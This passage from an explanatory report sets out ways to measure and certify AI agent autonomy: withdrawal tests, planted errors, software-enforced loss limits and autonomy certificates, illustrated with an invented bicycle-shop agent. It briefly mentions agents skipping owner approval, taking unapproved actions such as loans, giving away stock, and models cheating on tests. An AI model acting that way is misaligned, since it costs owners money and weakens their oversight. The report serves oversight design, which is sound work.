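**Human minutes per 100 deals** counts all the time people spend on approvals, corrections, monitoring and rescues. An evaluator should compare two periods only if the deals were of similar difficulty and value, the results met the same minimum standard, and the people caught the same share of planted errors. The evaluator should also record setup time separately, because an owner could otherwise lower the count by moving work into setup.

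Suppose the bicycle owner spends 240 minutes per 100 sales with the old model and 120 with the new one, but catches eight of ten planted errors with the old model and only four of ten with the new one. When the owner checks as carefully as before, the new model takes 200 minutes of the owner's time per 100 sales. The new model therefore saves the owner 40 minutes, and the other 80 came from checking less carefully.

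**The longest period without help before results fall** starts when people stop contributing and ends when results drop below a minimum chosen beforehand. Evaluators should report it in both days and deals, with the results of several runs, because one lucky month is a poor predictor of the next.

**A withdrawal test** finds out which human contribution the agent depends on. An assisted evaluation starts with no help and adds it, whereas a withdrawal test starts with a working business and takes one contribution away at a time:

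1. Record the normal results and everything people do for the agent.
2. Set a minimum result and a loss limit, enforced by software that the agent can't change.
3. Remove one contribution and keep the rest.
4. Stop when the trial period ends, the results fall below the minimum or the loss reaches the limit.
5. Restore the contribution, then remove the next one.
6. Finally, remove together all the contributions that seemed unnecessary.

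The last step matters because one contribution can make up for the loss of another. The owner might notice a buyer who keeps claiming false refunds either in the log or when deciding on a refund. Removing either check alone would appear harmless, even though removing both would let the fraud continue.

### A withdrawal test on the bicycle agent

Suppose the owner spends 60 of the 240 minutes a week updating the agent's price limits on Mondays, 40 deciding on large refunds and 140 reading the log in the evenings. The weekly margin is normally $1,200, and the owner sets a minimum of $1,100. Each trial lasts up to four weeks and has a loss limit of $400, measured as the total shortfall from the normal margin. All the results are invented.

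| Contribution removed | Value of the owner's time per week | Margin in weeks 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Price updates | $30 | $1,200, $1,170, $1,120, $980 |
| Refund decisions | $20 | $1,190 each week |
| Reading the log | $70 | $1,200 each week |

Without price updates, the agent stays above the minimum for three weeks and falls below it in the fourth. The trial costs $330 in lost margin, which is within the limit. Skipping every other update saves $30 of the owner's time every two weeks and loses nothing, a gain of $15 a week. Skipping two in a row saves $60 every three weeks but loses $30, a gain of $10 a week. The owner should therefore update the limits every second week, even though the agent can go longer before its results become unacceptable.

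The agent can take over the refund decisions, because the owner's time costs more than the $10 a week the agent loses on them.

Nothing went wrong during those four weeks, so reading the log appears to be worthless. To test this, the evaluator plants an error that makes the agent overpay one seller by $10 on three bicycles a day. An owner who reads the log every evening finds the error after losing $30. If the owner doesn't read it, the loss reaches the $400 limit on the fourteenth day. Reading the log saves about $370 per error of this kind and costs $70 a week, so it is worth the money if such errors occur about every five weeks or more often.

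The loss limit is a form of human help, because a person chose it and has to restart the agent after the limit stops it. It would be fair to report that in the price trial the agent went three weeks without new price limits, with its other help in place and a $400 limit on losses. Reporting that it "ran alone for three weeks" would claim much more than the trial showed.

Real margins also vary for reasons unrelated to the test. If the weekly margin has a standard deviation of $150, the $220 drop in the fourth week could easily be partly bad luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting drop of $80 at the usual 0.05 significance level, the owner would need about 55 weeks with the contribution and 55 without it. Few models stay current that long. Running many copies in a simulated market is faster, and the owner could then confirm the largest effects with real bicycles.

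### What an autonomy certificate would contain

Shops and other agents can't run a withdrawal test on every agent that contacts them, but they could rely on the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. Each certificate would state the agent's maximum autonomy level for a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. The agent's metadata would include the certificate so that other developers and agents could read it.

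To get an autonomy certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on the safety cases that engineers use to argue that a system is safe in a given setting. The case sets out what the agent must do to qualify for a level, and gives arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. An outside body would test the agent, and Feng and colleagues suggest this could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. If the agent failed, the developer could revise the agent or the case and try again.

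"No higher" is the difficult part, because the developer has to show that something doesn't happen. Suppose the bicycle agent's developer seeks a Level 4 certificate for refunds, so the agent must ask its owner before paying any refund above $50. The outside body stages 500 such refunds, and the agent asks every time. Statistically, the agent could still fail to ask up to about 0.6% of the time. At five large refunds a week, that could mean one or two unapproved refunds a year. If the payment software blocks every large refund until the owner signs it, the body can inspect the block and needs far less testing.

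After a change to the agent's specifications or environment, the developer would have to go through the procedure again. There is good evidence for such a strict rule:

- **A new model** can behave differently with the same instructions. In the pricing experiments, one prompt led GPT-4 to charge more than the competitive price and DeepSeek-V3.1 to charge less.
- **A new tool** creates new things to approve. An agent that asks before every purchase may not ask before taking out a loan, because nobody tested it with a tool for borrowing.
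- **A new market** brings different people. Similar versions of Claudius made money in Anthropic's offices and gave away their stock to journalists.

A certificate also describes only the agent, not how the owner oversees it. It can show that the agent asks for approval, but the owner may approve every request without reviewing it.

### The cost of reassessment

METR's time-horizon test gives some idea of how long reassessment takes. Its roughly 1,000 runs need only about a day in theory, but in practice the process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR skips some models, but it still added results for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, all from one company, in under ten weeks. A certifying body would face a much larger queue, since every agent built on a model would need reassessment when that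 model changed.

Reassessment could be expensive for a small business. The bicycle agent has $500 a week left after its operating costs. If a new model arrives every ten weeks and each reassessment costs $1,000 (an invented price), certification costs $100 a week, a fifth of that surplus. The owner could skip two of every three new models and cut the cost to about $33 a week, but only while the AI company keeps the old model available.

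Feng and colleagues would allow a faster renewal after minor updates. But it is hard to decide which updates are minor, because a small change in a model's version number can come with a large change in behaviour. A safer way to save time is to retest only what depends on the model. A spending cap enforced by the payment account works the same way with any model, so the body could carry that result over and retest the agent's judgement. The agent could trade under a lower cap until the retest is complete.

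Whether a full reassessment is worth paying for depends mostly on how much money the agent can lose. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of breaking a rule the old one followed, and could spend a week's budget before anyone noticed. With the bicycle agent's weekly cap of $9,000, the expected loss is $450, less than the $1,000 cost of reassessment. With a cap of $50,000, the expected loss is $2,500, so the reassessment is worth paying for. These figures include only the owner's losses. A marketplace that also has to protect its buyers and sellers has reason to require reassessment at a lower cap than the owner would choose.
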